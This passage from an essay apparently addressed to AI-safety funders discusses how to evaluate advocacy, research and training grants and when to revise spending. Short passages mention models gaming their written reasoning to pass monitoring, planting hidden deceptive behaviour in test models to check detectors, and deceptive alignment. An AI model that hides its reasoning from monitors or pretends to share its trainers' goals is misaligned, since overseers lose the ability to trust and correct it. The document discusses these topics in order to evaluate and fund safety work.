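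Other methods give different answers. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for every member's statements and another to score them. It found only about 20 members who took AGI seriously, no substantial statement on AI from 151, and no partisan divide, though its author calls the method noisy. When the AIPN count stood at 39, it was also fairly even, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. But for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a reporter asked members about AI more generally and found a sharp partisan divide. Both findings can be true, because a Republican can worry about superintelligence and still oppose regulating it. A public statement is therefore weak evidence of how a member will vote.

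Bill sponsorship is better evidence, and anyone can check it in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, which lists the sponsor, cosponsors and status of each federal AI bill. A statement can lead to a bill. In June 2025, for example, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, described the risks of AI that automates AI research, as *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* noted at the time. Thirteen months later he and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to be able to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

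Legislators sometimes announce bills well before introducing them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September that Sanders had announced legislation, but almost two weeks later WLRN still listed it as not formally introduced. Votes are the strongest sign, but party leaders allow few. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* found no bill close to becoming law before the November elections.

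### Checking research and training

An independent team should be able to repeat a research result with its own code, preferably on another company's model. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers succeeded on tests they had never seen, but the experimenters had chosen those tests. A replication by another group would be stronger evidence than a second paper from the same group.

Adoption is harder to verify because a company can endorse a practice and carry it out badly. For example, reading a model's written reasoning works as a safety check only if training doesn't teach the model to make that reasoning look good. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* points out that Anthropic has repeatedly trained against the written reasoning by accident. The funder should ask a company's engineers which released models use a method, how often it runs and whether they kept it for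 the next model. She should also ask whether they were already building something similar.

Some research won't have a user for years, so the funder needs a test other than whether anyone uses it. If a grantee is developing a way to detect deception, a second team could train hidden deceptive behaviour into some of 20 models, and the grantee would have to identify those models without help. If both teams agree on a pass mark beforehand, the grantee can't redefine success later.

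Charbel Raphael, who co-founded the training programme ML4Good and heads CeSIA, reports that participants' own estimates imply about half of their work wouldn't be happening without the programme. About 150 of ML4Good's roughly 400 alumni work in the field, so if the estimate is right, it added the equivalent of about 75 people. But participants can't know what they would have done otherwise, so it is worth paying for a study that compares them with similar rejected applicants. If that study found that 30% of the rejected applicants had entered the field anyway, to use an invented figure, the programme would have raised the share from 30% to 37.5% and added only 30 people.

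### Giving credit to the right group

The number of meetings a group holds measures its effort, not its results. The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and none of the bills it helped edit passed. A group that expects its funder to count meetings will also choose the offices that are easiest to get into.

The events of September 2026 show how easily a group could take credit for something it didn't cause. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September with a warning that went viral. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that dozens of lawmakers were promoting AI bills within days, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the same surge. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources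 credited the resignation with much of the impetus for a bipartisan Senate bill.

An advocacy group that briefed 50 offices in August would have seen many of them speak out in September. Its briefings may have helped, since people who already know an argument are quicker to recognise a warning. To find out, the funder would have to compare those offices with similar ones the group hadn't briefed.

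A coalition of three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, California's disclosure law, and each group can truthfully say that it helped. A funder who credits each group with the whole law counts it three times. The invented figures below show why the credit is hard to divide.

| Groups working on a bill | Chance that it passes | Added by the last group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – |
| One | 20% | 10 points |
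| Two | 40% | 20 points |
| Three | 45% | 5 points |

Together the three groups add 35 percentage points to the chance, but if one closed, the chance would fall by only five. A funder deciding whether to renew one grant should use the five-point figure, provided the other two groups will continue. If she pays for all three and is thinking of leaving the field, she should use 35.

In this example, the second group adds twice as much as the first, so a funder who rejects it as redundant would be turning down the most valuable one. This fits the argument of CeSIA's head that officials need to hear about a problem from several independent people. He has also found that when people told him an institution was "already covered", it sometimes meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023. No one has measured how many voices an official needs to hear, and the third group in the table adds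 very little. Before deciding that an office needs no more advocates, a funder should ask its staff how many separate groups have raised the subject with them.

### Tracing bills and recording forecasts

To find out what a group contributed to a bill, an evaluator can collect every dated draft, mark the clauses that changed, and look for the same wording in earlier proposals from advocates, companies and other legislatures. If an audit clause first appears in a draft of 10 March and matches an advocate's memo of 1 March, the memo is a plausible source. But if a company's lobbyist had already proposed the same words in January, the memo probably made little difference.

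The evaluator should also interview the staff who made the change, and ask where the wording came from before she mentions any group, because a polite staffer will agree that a visitor was helpful. She should choose the interviewees herself, since a grantee would suggest its friends. The FRONTIER Act would make a good test, because Lori Trahan's office is rewriting it and the people involved still remember why they changed each clause.

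Recording forecasts makes it harder to change the account of what was expected once the results are in. Before the funder pays, an advocacy group could write down how likely each office is to sponsor a particular bill by a certain date, with and without the grant. If the group gives ten offices a 30% chance each, about three should sponsor the bill. An accurate forecast shows that the group understands Congress, but the group may not have changed anyone's mind.

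A lottery could show whether briefings make offices more likely to sponsor a bill. Suppose a group has time to brief 20 of 40 equally promising offices and draws lots to choose them. Later, six of the briefed offices and two of the others sponsor the bill. If the briefings had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the briefed offices about 12% of the time. Several groups would therefore have to pool their results before a funder could rely on them.

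### What a new timeline forecast is worth

A funder could also change her plans whenever someone publishes a new forecast. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated how much she would gain from this, using a spending model he had built with Guillaume Corlouer. He found the best spending schedule for short timelines, with a median of 2027, and for medium timelines, with a median of 2039. He then calculated the chance of success if a funder followed the schedule for the wrong timelines. The percentages below include the model's discount for other disasters.

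| | Short timelines are right | Medium timelines are right |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the short-timeline schedule | 21.3% | 12.7% |
| Success with the medium-timeline schedule | 17.8% | 17.2% |
| Relative gain from changing to the right schedule | 20% | 35% |

Cook's summary gives a 40% gain for moving from near certainty in medium timelines to short ones, and 20% for the opposite move. His detailed results show the reverse, which is more plausible because a funder who wrongly expects AI soon spends money she can't get back, while one who wrongly expects it later will still have spent some of hers before it arrives. In Cook's second model, where the community builds up skills and staff as well as money, the gain from correctly moving to medium timelines was 45%.

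Those gains are for people who were nearly certain and wrong. Cook found little or no gain from changing one's probability by less than ten percentage points. The table helps explain why. If a funder could choose only between the two schedules, she should switch to the short one when she gives short timelines more than a 56% chance. Moving from 50% to 60% would make her switch but raise her chance of success by less than 2% in relative terms. Even if she started at 50% and learned for certain which timelines were right, her chance of success would rise by at most 10% on average.

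The inputs are Cook's guesses, and the gains apply to the whole field's spending schedule, not to one donor's choice between options. In the earlier three-option example, a new forecast wouldn't have changed a small donor's choice. Cook and Corlouer also found that the best spending schedule usually did 15% to 50% better than a simple projection of the field's actual spending, and Cook considers this improvement comparable to the largest gains from better timeline forecasts.

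A funder who followed every forecast would have shifted towards later dates in 2025, back again in spring 2026, hardly at all in August and sharply in November. Each change costs money because she has to end some contracts and find new grantees. If a change wastes 5% of her budget, a gain of under 2% doesn't justify it, but the gain of about 8% from moving from 50% to 75% on short timelines does. In Cook's example, that move shifts the median from 2030 to 2028.

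A reasonable rule for whoever sets the split is to ignore new forecasts unless they change her probability of short timelines by about 25 percentage points and she still agrees with the change a month later. People who are already sure of short timelines have the most to gain from checking whether they are right, especially if they are giving up savings or training to act quickly.

### A sample review rule

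Suppose the funder gives $8.5 million to advocacy groups in half-yearly instalments and keeps $1.5 million in reserve. She reviews the split every 30 June and 31 December. Between those dates, she changes it only if one of five events occurs.

| Trigger | Test | Option it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | AI does serious harm outside the company that built it, and members of both parties ask for proposals | Engagement, with money from the reserve within a week | Officials will want proposals for only a short time |
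| Election | Control of the White House or a chamber of Congress changes, with the next chance on 7 November 2028 | Engagement, through groups that the winners trust | New officials need advice and have fewer settled positions |
| Binding law | A law in force makes developers change how they build or test models | Technical research | Companies have to use a method, so a better one is worth more |
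| Jump in automated AI research | Outside evaluators at two companies find that AI has at least tripled the pace of progress | Technical research that companies can use within months | New recruits and new laws would probably come too late |
| Large new funder | A donor pays at least $100 million a year into one option | Whatever the donor leaves out, probably engagement | The next dollar does less good where the new money goes |

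The conditions for changing the split have to be worded exactly. CeSIA's head recalls that AI safety researchers broadly agreed they would treat deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its trainers' goals, as a reason to shut everything down. When Anthropic published evidence of something similar, experts were arguing within days about whether it counted.

The thresholds are judgements, and the funder may prefer others. The test for automated research requires two companies because the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI conflicts. If that test is met, she should keep paying advocates who can persuade officials to use existing powers, and stop paying for new statutes and beginners' courses. She should count a new donor's payments and ignore pledges, since donors can take years to move their money. If the new donor's grantees can't find managers, training managers may become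 the best use of the funder's next dollar.

The funder shouldn't change the split just because a bill is introduced, since most bills never become law. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, tests of whether a shutdown works on hundreds of agents at once would become much more useful. The funder should still keep some money for advocates, who can press the agency to enforce the law and can oppose its repeal. House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI before they won the chamber, so the June review should check whether the committee exists and who sits on it.

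She also needs a rule for when nothing dramatic happens. Two years without a new law is normal even for good lobbyists, so it isn't a reason to stop funding them. She could stop funding a group in December 2027 if staffers can't name anything it changed and the offices it briefed haven't sponsored more bills than similar offices.

### Commitments that are hard to reverse

The funder can easily withhold an instalment or let a six-month contract end, but she can't recover money a grantee has spent, or take back a gift to a donor-advised fund and use it for lobbying. Researchers can't unpublish a method that turns out to help people misuse AI. Some advocacy also has lasting effects on everyone else, for example if a campaign succeeds in creating a licensing system or makes AI safety look partisan.

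Closing an organisation is often as hard to undo as starting one, because its staff find other jobs and the officials they knew move on. Suppose a funder can keep an advocacy group going for $500,000 until the next review, which will settle whether she needs it. If she closes the group now and needs it later, rebuilding it will cost $2 million. Keeping it is cheaper on average if the chance that she will need it is above 25%, even without counting the time rebuilding would take.

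She should ask for more evidence before a step she can't reverse. But waiting is irreversible too if AI arrives in the meantime, so she shouldn't postpone every such step. She can often pay for a smaller version first, such as one state campaign before a national one, or six months of a research project before committing to five years.

The engineer can reverse most of her choices. She can leave a fellowship after 12 weeks, drop out of a degree or return to research after a year in a legislator's office. Publicly accusing a former employer of recklessness is harder to reverse. It may influence Congress more than a year of briefings, as Coxon's resignation apparently did, but it could also rule out any future job inside an AI company.
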